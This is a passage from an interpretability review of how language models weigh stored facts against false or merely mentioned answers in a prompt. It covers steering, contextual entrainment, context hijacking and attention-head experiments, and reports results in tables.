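Dividing by the length of *d* leaves only its direction, and α sets the strength of the push. Applying it at layer 11 of Qwen3.5-9B with α = 10 raised the correction rate on the 134 premises from 0%, which was true by construction, to 58.2%. An instruction to check facts raised it to only 20.5%. On a sample of 20 premises, the calculated direction produced a correction rate of 50%, compared with 10% for a random direction of the same strength, so disturbing the network doesn't by itself explain the result.

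As a side effect, accuracy on a set of difficult exam questions fell from 77.6% to 61.0%. The 58.2% also includes responses that expressed doubt but still used the false premise.

A second method finds the words that receive much more attention in late layers than in early ones, then amplifies them near the end of the network. It corrected 32.8% of the premises and didn't reduce exam accuracy. It worked better on wrong details (43.0%) than on invented events (14.5%).

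The gains were smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. Without either intervention, this model corrected 39.6% of the same premises, which the researchers had selected because Qwen failed on them. Steering raised that to 53.7%. With the instruction to check facts, it corrected 38.1%.

Steering the network's internal state can make the model object again, but this doesn't establish that the model had detected the error beforehand. The steering direction comes from comparing plain requests with restricted ones, so adding it may just weaken the restrictions' influence. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the steered answers still followed the requested length and format, which would help test this. They also don't report how often steering makes the model object to true statements.

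### Correcting a text that should stay as it is

A model that corrects more false statements isn't always better. A teacher who asks for a summary of a student's essay needs the summary to keep the student's mistakes. If the model silently corrects 2008 to 2012, Chen and colleagues count that as a success, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, would count it as a failure.

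Researchers replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with false ones. One method added random noise to a name's vector and chose the nearest word in the vocabulary. The other asked a language model for a plausible substitute of the same type, such as another person or place. They then told eight models to summarise the altered texts, or to rephrase them while preserving their meaning. They counted a restoration when the original name appeared in the output and the false one didn't.

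Restoration rates for summaries are low, at 1.5 to 7.7% of the replaced names, partly because summaries leave out most names. The table therefore also gives restorations as a share of the cases where the summary contained exactly one of the two names.

| Model | Restored, nearest-word method | False name kept | Share restored, nearest-word method | Share restored, plausible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
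| o4-mini | 7.7% | 10.0% | 43% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 10.6% | 36% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 10.7% | 33% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 18.0% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 11.4% | 20% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 29.7% | 6% | 5% |

The last column is more relevant here because plausible substitutes are closer to planted answers such as Oslo. The nearest-word method reduces a multi-word name to a single word, which can make the text odd enough for a model to repair it from context. With either method, larger models in the same family restored more names. This agrees with the completion tests, where larger models were generally better at keeping their stored answers.

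Some restorations may not involve recall. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe altering the first appearance of each name, so the correct name may have remained later in the text, where a model could copy it. When they excluded names that appeared more than once, GPT-4o's restoration rate for plausible substitutes in the first quarter of a text fell from 4.4% to 1.7%. Among cases in which the summary contained exactly one of the two names, the rate fell from about 12% to 8%. Repeated names therefore explain some of the effect but probably not all of it.

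The summary prompt also never told the models to preserve errors, so correcting them didn't violate any explicit instruction. When Li, Zhang and colleagues told the models to use only the given text and not their own knowledge, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o made about half as many corrections for the nearest-word method. This instruction made the two models more faithful to false text, as "no disclaimers" did in the other study.

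"Repeat exactly" is a stricter request than either of these. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, had already tested similar requests. In one winning entry, models had to repeat sentences that contained small mistakes, and larger models were more likely to fix the mistakes. In another, they had to give a well-known saying with a different last word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. In both, the learned text overrode the instruction, whereas GPT-J followed the instruction when it continued "Repeat exactly" with "Oslo".

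## Prompts that assert nothing false, and a theory of why they still mislead

A prompt that gives Oslo as England's capital both makes a false claim and mentions the word "Oslo". The model may be responding to the claim, or to the mention alone through *priming*, in which a word becomes more probable because it or a related word appeared earlier. The experiments so far mostly test both at once. Control prompts that mention a wrong answer without asserting it help to separate the two effects.

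### Negated statements

GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) found that the model answers "Chicago" if the prompt first states that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago. They call this effect *context hijacking*. The added sentence is true and gives no reason to change the answer.

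They tested it on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer. They added up to five copies of "Do not think of Guam" before each prompt, replacing "Guam" with that prompt's wrong answer. For four types of fact, they also tried sentences that rule out the wrong answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is not located in Guam". The models were GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B, and the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma.

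Jiang and colleagues measured how often the wrong answer was more probable than the right one. This share rose significantly with the first added sentence and rose further with more copies. They plot the rates as curves and don't list the values. Telling the model not to think of the *right* answer lowered that share.

This measure can rise without a rise in overrides, because Jiang and colleagues didn't limit the dataset to facts that each model knew, and because a wrong answer can outrank the right one while some third word is the model's first choice. Their individual examples show overrides, but the prompts differ between models. One negated sentence was enough for GPT-2 and the base Gemma model. The instruction-trained Gemma model gave "Chicago" after a further true sentence about the Chicago river, and LLaMA gave it after eight copies of the negated sentence. These prompts also put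 "Therefore" before the final sentence, which may have led the models to complete it as a conclusion from the sentence before it.

Some of the negated sentences may be false. For questions about a person's native language, the added sentence states that the person cannot speak the wrong language, but someone whose native language is French may well speak English too.

Copying can't fully explain the effect. For questions about languages, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answer in the "Do not think of" sentence with the name of a country, such as "France" instead of "French". The prompt no longer contained the wrong answer, but it still made that answer more likely to rank above the correct one.

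In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) studied instructions not to mention a concept. The forbidden concept became more accessible immediately after the instruction. The effect was stronger when the text that followed was longer or had meaningful content, while repetitive text helped the model suppress the concept. They identified a few attention heads in the middle layers that amplify the forbidden words.

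### A single unrelated word

The simplest control prompt in *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds one random word before a question. The researchers compared it with three kinds of sentence, using facts from the dataset that Hernandez and colleagues built. The table shows their examples for the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are".

| Context | Text before the question | Word whose probability they measured |
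|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| False | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

In all five models (GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters), every kind of context raised the probability of the word it contained. Niu and colleagues call this *contextual entrainment*. Without the context, these words usually had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100.

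A gain of this size wouldn't usually override a stored answer that the model gives a high probability. In the invented example, London remained more likely than Oslo even after Oslo's odds rose about 150-fold. The gain could override an answer that is only slightly more likely than the alternative, or add to another effect.

Irrelevant and random contexts slightly lowered the correct answer's logit in every model except the instruction-trained one, but related contexts could help. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russia and Russian they shifted to words such as "Spanish".

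False contexts had a stronger effect than true ones. When the question was about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" as an answer by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia". Each sentence mentions its continent once, so the mention alone doesn't explain the difference. The false sentence also makes no claim about Greece, so it doesn't supply a wrong answer to the question. The result shows that a sentence's content affects how strongly it primes a word, but not how a model responds to a false claim about the subject of the question.

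Entrainment can occur without a repeated phrase, unlike *induction*, the phrase-matching copying that Xu and colleagues suggested as the cause of repeated sentences. The repetition-distracted prompts given to GPT-J could trigger both effects, because they mention Oslo and then repeat the exact words that came before it. This may help explain why the override in GPT-J was nearly total, whereas a single random word has a much smaller effect.

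Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. They measured the average log-probability per token of a sentence as the model's response to a question, with and without that sentence earlier in the prompt. Sentences became more probable after appearing in the prompt, even if they were false statements about the question's subject, such as "Tokyo is part of France". The effect was weaker in larger models.

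### Finding and switching off the responsible heads

Niu and colleagues searched the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B for those behind entrainment. They gave each head a switch that multiplies its output by one or zero, then trained the switches to increase the correct answer's lead over the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. Training the switches together allows the method to find heads that matter only in combination, which testing them one at a time could miss.

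The search selected 36 heads for capital cities. For other relations, it selected between 30 heads (official languages) and 110 (which company makes a product), or about 3 to 11% of all heads. The table shows average results for capitals on prompts the researchers had not used to choose the heads.

| Heads | Distracting context | Correct answer's logit | Distracting word's logit | Distracting word's average rank |
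|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on | No | 19.51 | 8.75 | 1,757 |
| All on | Yes | 20.68 | 12.99 | 38 |
| 36 off | No | 19.49 | 7.87 | 1,707 |
| 36 off | Yes | 21.21 | 8.01 | 1,290 |

The context raised the distracting word's logit by 4.24 with all heads on, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off. It still raised the correct answer's logit by 1.72, so turning off the heads didn't simply stop the model from using the added text. Accuracy on arithmetic, spelling and translation tests fell by at most 3 percentage points.

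The correct answer had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, even though the context moved a wrong capital from around 1,757th place to around 38th. In this test, entrainment was easy to measure but didn't cause overrides.

The gap between the right and wrong answers could be much smaller on individual prompts. In one, the researchers stated falsely that Moscow is the capital of Germany, then asked for the capital of Nigeria. Berlin was the second most probable answer, only 0.86 logits behind the correct one, and Moscow was fourth. The prompt never mentioned Berlin, so the false statement seems to have primed Germany's real capital as well as Moscow. Turning off the 36 heads dropped Berlin to 53rd place and Moscow to 68th.

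The search chose heads that, when switched off, widened the gap between the correct and distracting answers. Its success on new prompts shows that switching off these heads is enough to remove most of the effect, but other sets of heads might work too. These heads also may not be the ones that determine whether the model gives a stored answer or a planted one, because the question and the context were about different countries.

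The selected heads varied between relations, and Niu and colleagues concluded that they are task-specific. Liu and Chu ran a similar search for 16 relations and found some overlap. The heads selected in at least eight of the searches made up 2 to 4% of each model's heads, and switching them off reduced entrainment without hurting the model's performance.

### Why unrelated text weakens the correct answer

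Entrainment raises the logit of a rival answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that unrelated text often lowered the correct answer's logit too. The table shows how different contexts changed the logit of "Berlin" for one example prompt, "The capital of Germany is".

| Text before the question | Change in Berlin's logit |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
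| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A sentence about computers lowered Berlin's logit almost as much as a false statement about Germany's capital did. This drop matters only if the logits of competing answers don't drop with it.

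Averaged over many facts, a short unrelated statement lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45 in Llama 3.1 8B, but reduced its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28. An unrelated passage of about 100 tokens reduced the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short statement increased the correct answer's lead.

Kukreja and colleagues then looked for the cause. The feed-forward blocks still added attributes of the subject at the subject's own position, so the information about Germany had not disappeared. Some attention heads carried content from the unrelated words to the end of the prompt. To find the heads involved in the loss, they scored each one by

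attention to the unrelated text × fall in the head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit

and averaged this over many prompts, counting any rise in the contribution as zero. They call the heads with the highest scores *intrusion heads*.

A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, so the researchers could separate the unrelated text's contribution from that of the rest of the prompt. The unrelated text's contribution increased support for the words in that text and had almost no direct effect on the correct answer. The correct answer lost support because the heads contributed less from the rest of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the selected heads' direct support for the correct answer fell by 2.95, and only 0.04 of this came from the unrelated text. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by only 0.06, so this explanation accounts for much less of the effect there.

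Competition for attention may be part of the reason. A head's attention weights sum to one, so any attention it gives to new text is taken from other tokens. In GPT-2 XL, some of it came from the words that specify the relation, but in Llama, nearly all of it came from the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about Germany. Much of the fall in support also occurred with neutral filler, which suggests that adding any text at all causes part of the fall.

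The researchers next stopped about ten of these heads in each model from attending to the irrelevant material at the point where the model produces its answer. They had chosen the heads using a factual recall task and left out those that help the model use relevant evidence. On four other tasks, covering school mathematics, questions about Wikipedia passages and medical questions, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant material. Blocking a broader set of 20 heads, some of which also retrieve useful evidence, recovered only 30%.

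The 57% is an average of uneven results from four tasks, and one of the four figures comes from only two models. For the medical questions, the main results give a recovery of 63%, but an appendix gives 45% for the conditions in which the researchers tested all three interventions. Using the lower figure would reduce the overall average to about 52%. The measure also leaves out cases in which the added text did no harm. In one such case, an irrelevant abstract raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and blocking the heads lowered it to 57%.

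Replacing the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt with one from a run without the irrelevant material recovered 97.6% of the loss. This method requires knowing which material is irrelevant and running the model without it, so it is a diagnostic, not a practical remedy. None of the four tasks measures resistance to a planted answer.

Kukreja and colleagues report that their 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads in Llama 3.1 8B include none of the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals. Two randomly chosen sets of these sizes would share no heads about half the time, so this is weak evidence that the model uses separate heads for the two functions. The two sets also differ in position, with 17 of the 20 intrusion heads in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

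### Recall as associative memory

Jiang and colleagues explain context hijacking by treating the model as an *associative memory*, a system that retrieves an item from partial clues. "France" and "capital" are each clues to "Paris", and together they identify it. If retrieval depends on accumulating clues, words associated with a wrong answer can shift the result even when the sentence containing them denies that answer.

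They made this precise with an artificial task. Each word is a list of *m* yes-or-no features, so there are 2^m possible words. For each hidden answer, the task generates a context of other words, favouring those that resemble the answer:

probability of a context word ∝ e^(−D/β)

Here D is the number of features in which the word differs from the answer, and β controls how quickly the probability falls as D grows. The network receives the context and has to output the answer.

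Jiang and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single layer can do this with as few errors as required, if the context is long enough. Their proof gives equal attention to every word and scores each possible answer by a simple rule:

score of an answer = share of context words that differ from it in exactly one feature

Suppose there are three features and the rival answers are 000 and 111. The words 001, 010 and 100 count towards the first answer, while 110, 101 and 011 count towards the second. If six of ten context words support 000 and four support 111, 000 wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding five words that support 111 reverses the scores. The rule doesn't depend on word order or grammar, so "not" can't cancel the effect of the words around it.

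The proof assumes at least three features, no random noise in the context, and word vectors at right angles to one another. It also requires very long contexts, about 93,000 words for the eight-word vocabulary above with β at 1 and an error rate of 10%. The experiments typically used contexts of 256 words, so the larger figure reflects a limitation of the proof and is not a realistic estimate.

Small networks that Jiang and colleagues trained on the task learned something similar to the rule. They replaced the trained *value matrix*, which transforms the information that attention gathers, with the one from the proof. This reduced accuracy far less than a random replacement did. They also mixed the contexts of two answers and found that the network shifted towards the second answer as more of the words came from that answer's context.

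The theory explains priming by related words better than priming by the answer itself. In the artificial task, an answer never appears in its own context, and the scoring rule doesn't let a word add to its own score. Mentioning "France" could therefore raise the score of "French", but mentioning "Guam" would raise the scores of words similar to "Guam", not of "Guam" itself. Explaining the simplest form of entrainment, in which a word becomes more likely because it appeared in the prompt, requires an additional copying mechanism. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that networks with several layers behave differently and can develop the attention heads that perform induction.

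### Why deeper models might resist better

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another theory in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*. They treat the effect as a competition between what a model learned in training and what it learns from the prompt. In their setup, each training prompt gives the network *n* labelled points from two classes and a new point to classify. The correct boundary between the classes varies from prompt to prompt around an average, which the network can memorise.

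The theory uses a simplified transformer that can carry out *gradient descent*, a method that improves an estimate in repeated small steps. Each layer performs one step. The network starts from the memorised average boundary and adjusts it to fit the examples in the prompt.

To mislead it, Li and colleagues fill the prompt with N copies of one example. It lies on the boundary at the point closest to the one the network has to classify, and it carries the opposite label. Each step moves the estimate towards this example and away from the right answer. For a network with L layers and points described by *d* numbers, the error rate is at most

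c₁ − c₂ × (1 − Nd/(nL))^L

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and the formula omits constant and logarithmic factors inside the brackets. The bound rises with the number of misleading copies. It falls with more layers and with longer training prompts, because the best step size is then smaller and the misleading examples have less influence.

Li and colleagues tested these predictions on four GPT-2 models with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. They put repeated copies of a true negated sentence before questions about languages, countries, sports and cities, and counted how many copies it took to change the answer. In one example, the 12-layer model named basketball as Rafael Nadal's best sport after two copies of "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball." The 24-layer model did so after eight copies and the 36-layer model after 11. On average, the deeper models needed more copies.

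The theory correctly predicts the direction of the difference, but it doesn't seem to explain the size. If Nd/n is 0.5 and the omitted factors are ignored, the term (1 − Nd/(nL))^L is 0.500 with one layer, 0.600 with 12 and 0.605 with 48. Almost all of the benefit of depth comes from the first few layers, so the formula gives little reason to expect a 36-layer model to withstand several times as many copies as a 12-layer one. The omitted factors could change this only if they varied considerably with depth.

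The larger GPT-2 models also have more parameters in each layer, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Li and colleagues did isolate it in small networks trained on the classification task, including some with GPT-2's architecture and a fixed width. The deeper networks were again more robust. The GPT-2 averages leave out any question whose answer never changed within the model's length limit, so they understate the deeper models' advantage if those models had more such questions.

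Neither theory explains why a language model would fail to account for "not". The associative memory has no grammar, and the classification model treats the sentence about Nadal as an example with the label "basketball". Both theories assume that the negated sentence supports the wrong answer and derive the consequences.

### What the claim adds to the mention

When Fouilhé and colleagues negated the false statement about a capital, the larger Pythia models they tested gave the planted answer less often, but still sometimes gave it. Both asserting the false answer and merely mentioning it therefore seem to matter.

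Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how this balance changes with model size across seven Cerebras-GPT base models. Unlike Niu and colleagues, they used false statements about the same subject as the question. The table shows how much each context raised the logit of the wrong answer or random word it contained.

| Context | Example | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
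|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Calculator. | 0.82 | 1.97 |
| True statement about another subject | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| False statement about the same subject | The capital of Germany is Munich. | 9.69 | 2.30 |

As the models grew, the effect of a false statement fell to about a quarter of its original size, while the effect of a random word more than doubled. Both effects changed in the same directions in Pythia. The researchers suggest that larger models become better both at copying from the prompt and at rejecting content that conflicts with what they have learned. A random word contains no claim to reject, so only the better copying would change its effect.

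In the smallest model, the random word gained only 8% as much as the planted answer, which leaves the content of the statement to explain most of the effect. In the largest model, it gained 86% as much. This may not mean that priming explains nearly all of the remaining effect in larger models, because those models may also resist false claims. If they do, the 2.30 is what remains after a stronger push from the prompt and some resistance to it, and it can't be compared directly with the random word's gain.

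A random word such as "Calculator" is also a poor substitute for "Munich", because Munich is already a plausible answer to a question about a German city, and priming might boost a plausible answer more. A fairer control would compare how much "Munich" gains as an answer when each of three prompts comes before the question: the single word "Munich", the true sentence "The capital of Germany is not Munich", and the false sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich". The single word would measure the effect of mentioning the city, and the difference between the two sentences would measure how much the model's answer depends on what the sentence asserts.

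## Inside the network: where the stored and planted answers compete

Researchers who have a model's weights can trace the logits for Oslo and London back to the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that contributed to them. They can then see whether a false statement raised Oslo's logit, lowered London's, or did both, which they can't learn from the model's answers alone.

In the prompt "The capital city of England is Oslo. The capital city of England is", the two answers reach the last position by different routes. London arrives by way of the subject, as in ordinary recall, when later attention heads carry it from "England" to the end of the prompt. Oslo arrives by copying, which takes two steps in the standard account:

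1. A head in an early layer adds to each token's hidden state a trace of the token before it. The state at "Oslo" then contains the information that "is" came just before.
2. The last token of the prompt is also "is". A head in a later layer attends to positions whose trace matches the current token, which leads it to "Oslo", and it copies information about that word to the last position.

Researchers call the later head an *induction head*. What any head adds to a word's logit is a sum over the positions it attends to:

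contribution = Σ (attention to a position × effect of that position on the word's logit)

In the last row of the first section's invented example, London scored 20 and Oslo 22. The table splits these scores into contributions of this kind.

| Component (invented numbers) | Main source | London | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward blocks and other heads | Whole prompt | +9 | +6 |
| Subject heads | "England" | +6 | +1 |
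| Relation heads | "capital city" | +5 | +5 |
| Copying heads | First "Oslo" | 0 | +13 |
| Suppressing heads | First "Oslo" | 0 | −3 |
| Total | | 20 | 22 |

Oslo's logit is 2 higher than London's, which gives London a probability of 12%. Without the copying heads, London would lead by 11. Without the suppressing heads, Oslo would lead by 5, and London's probability would fall below 1%. If the suppressing heads attended to "Oslo" five times as strongly, they would subtract 15 instead of 3, and London would lead by 10. These calculations assume that nothing else in the network changes, but in a real model, altering one head also alters the input to every later layer.

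### The heads that favour each answer

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) measured such contributions in GPT-2 small, a base model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It used 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The planted answer scored higher than the stored one in 96% of these prompts.

At the last position, the average logits of both answers rose from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end. The planted answer's logit passed the stored answer's after the fifth layer, and the gap widened as both continued to rise. Attention contributed more to this gap than the feed-forward blocks did.

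Most of the effect came from a few heads. Four strongly favoured the planted answer: L9H6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero), L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied about 70% of all head contributions favouring the stored answer.

These two heads favour "Apple", but they attended mainly to "Google", as the copying heads did, rather than to "iPhone". They lowered the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other heads in the network, and did little to raise the logit of "Apple". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already identified L10H7 as a head that works against copying.

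When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of stored answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. The drop is small in percentage points because the model gave few stored answers to begin with, but removing the heads eliminated about five in six of them.

Strengthening the heads had a much larger effect. The researchers multiplied each head's attention from the last position to the planted word by five, the best of the four multipliers they tried. This raised the share of stored answers from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%.

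### Scaling a whole head

Yu and colleagues had applied a similar method to Pythia-1.4B, using their prompts that state a false capital and then ask a question. They used 200 example prompts to pick one *memory head*, which favoured the stored capital, and one *context head*, which favoured the planted one. They then multiplied each head's output by a constant and ran all 62,992 prompts again.

Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of planted answers from 26% to 86% and cut the share of stored answers from 43% to 4%. It also removed the advantage common countries had over rare ones. A negative multiplier makes the head subtract support it would otherwise add, which is a stronger change than removing the head, so the rise to 86% overstates how much the model normally depends on it.

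The reverse was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of stored answers only to 50%. Strengthening the context head raised the planted share by about 12 points but lowered the stored share by about 20, so more answers named neither city.

Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough to recover facts stored in feed-forward blocks. The two experiments also differed in that Yu and colleagues scaled everything their head added, while Ortu and colleagues targeted the rival answer directly by scaling only what their heads took from the planted word.

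The memory head doesn't seem to represent truth in general. Yu and colleagues examined its weights and found that it mostly promotes geographical words. On CounterFact, whose questions are more varied, the same scaling lowered the shares of both stored and planted answers.

### Protecting facts or suppressing copies

L10H7 and L11H10 might lower the logit of a planted answer because it is false, or they might lower the logit of any word the model is about to copy. Prompts that always contain a falsehood can't separate these explanations. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, therefore put the true answer in the first sentence, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by".

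Strengthening the heads now made GPT-2 less accurate. It gave the correct answer less than 90% of the time with a multiplier of five, and less than 70% of the time with a multiplier of ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% with a multiplier of ten, and its wrong answers were mostly words such as "the" and "also". The heads evidently suppress copying whether the copied word is true or false, which helps the stored answer only when the prompt is wrong.

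Suppressing the planted answer also doesn't ensure that the stored answer replaces it. About 62% of the GPT-2 prompts contain the correct answer in the subject, as "Honda Aviator" does. With a multiplier of ten, GPT-2 gave the stored answer for 71% of those prompts. For the rest, it gave the stored answer only 23% of the time and neither answer 45% of the time. Much of what looks like recall in GPT-2 may therefore be copying from the subject. Fewer of Pythia-6.9B's prompts contain such a hint, and in those without one, suppressing the planted answer still raised the share of stored answers from about 30% to 40%.

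Dotsinski and colleagues, who ran the other re-examination at the same university, found a similar pattern when the prompt ended with a question. Strengthening the two heads in GPT-2 cut the number of planted answers from 2,171 to 175, but raised the number of stored answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. The rest of the drop, about 1,400 prompts, went to answers that were neither planted nor stored.

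They also found a flaw in the original data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that each model knew, but without the falsehood, GPT-2's top answer was correct for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. Pythia's was correct for 9,137. The main result still held on the prompts that passed a proper filter, where strengthening the heads raised the stored answer's share from 5% to 46%.

The result was less consistent across subjects. In GPT-2, strengthening the heads made stored answers the majority in only three categories, which covered vehicles, computers and the internet, while planted answers still prevailed in the rest. Campregher and colleagues found even sharper differences between categories in Pythia-6.9B, where one head favoured the planted answer when the answer was a place and the stored answer when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so a search based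 on average effects would miss it.

The form of the sentences also mattered, even with the heads unchanged. The table shows how often GPT-2 gave the stored answer when Campregher and colleagues rewrote one or both sentences. The "Consider" form reads "Consider iPhone. It was developed by".

| First sentence | Second sentence | Stored answers, unchanged heads | Stored answers, attention × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
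| Normal | Normal | 4.1% | 50.3% |
| Normal | Consider | 6.0% | 61.8% |
| Consider | Normal | 21.9% | 76.5% |
| Consider | Consider | 0.5% | 29.0% |

The planted answer won most often when both sentences followed the longer pattern, which gives an induction head more text to match. Consistent with this, Dotsinski and colleagues found a much weaker override when a question replaced the unfinished sentence.

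Replacing "Redefine" with other openings, including "Repeat" and "This is true", changed the heads' strength only slightly and never changed which answer they supported. In GPT-2, an instruction seems to act on the same copying heads rather than activating a separate set.

Dotsinski and colleagues then looked for equally influential heads in Llama 3.1 8B and mostly failed to find them, with only one head, L27H20, clearly favouring the planted answer. Turning it off raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to 22%, as did strengthening the two heads that most favoured the stored answer. Influence over the answer may be spread across more heads in this model, or their method of choosing heads may miss those that act through later layers, because it measures only what each head adds directly to the logits.

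### Heads that change roles

The names *memory head* and *context head* suggest that each kind of attention head has a fixed job, either recalling stored answers or drawing on the prompt. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that conflicts arise in the later layers, where the two kinds of head bring together inconsistent information. Removing selected heads increased models' use of stored answers by 44.0%, and removing others increased their use of the prompt by 38.5%.

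Li and colleagues, who built the ParaConflict prompts, challenged this division of labour. Using both the single false sentences and the longer passages, they removed attention heads from a Gemma model one at a time and measured how the probability of each answer to questions about capitals changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the planted answer's probability after a single false sentence.

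| Head removed (layer, head) | Planted answer, one sentence | Planted answer, passage | Stored answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect. Removing head 3 in layer 9 helped the planted answer after one sentence but hurt it after a passage. The paper calls all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the planted answer would normally count as a memory head. The reversals show that a head's role can depend on the prompt, but a test of four heads in one model on one relation can't show how common they are.

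Removing more heads at once also did not always work better. After a false passage, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best single head to remove raised it to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to dependence between layers, because changing an early head changes the input to later ones.

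Their own method avoids the problem by running the model twice. It first selects heads whose effects don't reverse between types of prompt and records their outputs in an ordinary run. It then adds scaled copies of those outputs during a second run, so earlier changes can't distort them. In most of their tests, this recovered more stored answers than removing heads did.

Fouilhé and colleagues conclude from these results that Yu and colleagues' finding doesn't generalise well, and that scaling one head may not reliably steer a model towards either source. Results on CounterFact had already given reason to doubt this.

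Roles might also change when developers turn a base model into an assistant. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-trained versions of three models on ParaConflict facts. The table shows how often each version gave the planted answer.

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
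| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction training made all three models much more resistant to a bare falsehood but barely helped against a passage. In the completion tests, post-training made Qwen3 less resistant, so whether training raises or lowers resistance depends on the model or the prompts.

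Instruction training hardly changed which heads most affect the balance between the two answers. Pandere and colleagues ranked heads by how much a small change in each one's output would shift that balance. Eight or nine of the top ten were the same before and after training, and almost all the shared heads were in the upper half of the network. Only two or three heads in each model switched from promoting one answer to promoting the other. Instruction training seems to have changed how strongly the existing heads act, without adding new ones.

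Suppressing five context heads in the base models cut the share of planted answers by 83 percentage points in Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama. Suppressing five random late heads changed almost nothing. So a few heads can have a large effect even in models newer than GPT-2, which makes it more likely that the weak result in Llama 3.1 8B came partly from how the researchers chose the heads.

These findings don't contradict the role changes in Gemma, because Pandere and colleagues compared base and instruction-trained models on the same type of prompt, while Li and colleagues compared two types of prompt in the same model. A tool that controls a head in a base model might also work in the instruction-trained version but still fail when the falsehood comes in a longer passage.

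### Correct answers in the middle layers

If copying heads act late in the network, the correct answer might be readable in the middle layers before they override it. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt looked for this in *Overthinking the Truth*. They had 11 models classify short texts after reading up to 40 labelled examples. In the misleading condition, every example was mislabelled in a consistent way, so all sports articles might be labelled "business".

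Researchers used the logit lens to read a model's prediction after each layer. Correct and incorrect examples led to similar accuracy in the early layers. Then, at nearly the same depth for almost every dataset, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. In GPT-J, this split happened between layers 13 and 14 of 28.

The researchers then switched off parts of the later layers. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

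| Model | Correct examples | Wrong examples | Wrong, late attention off | Wrong, late feed-forward off | Wrong, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

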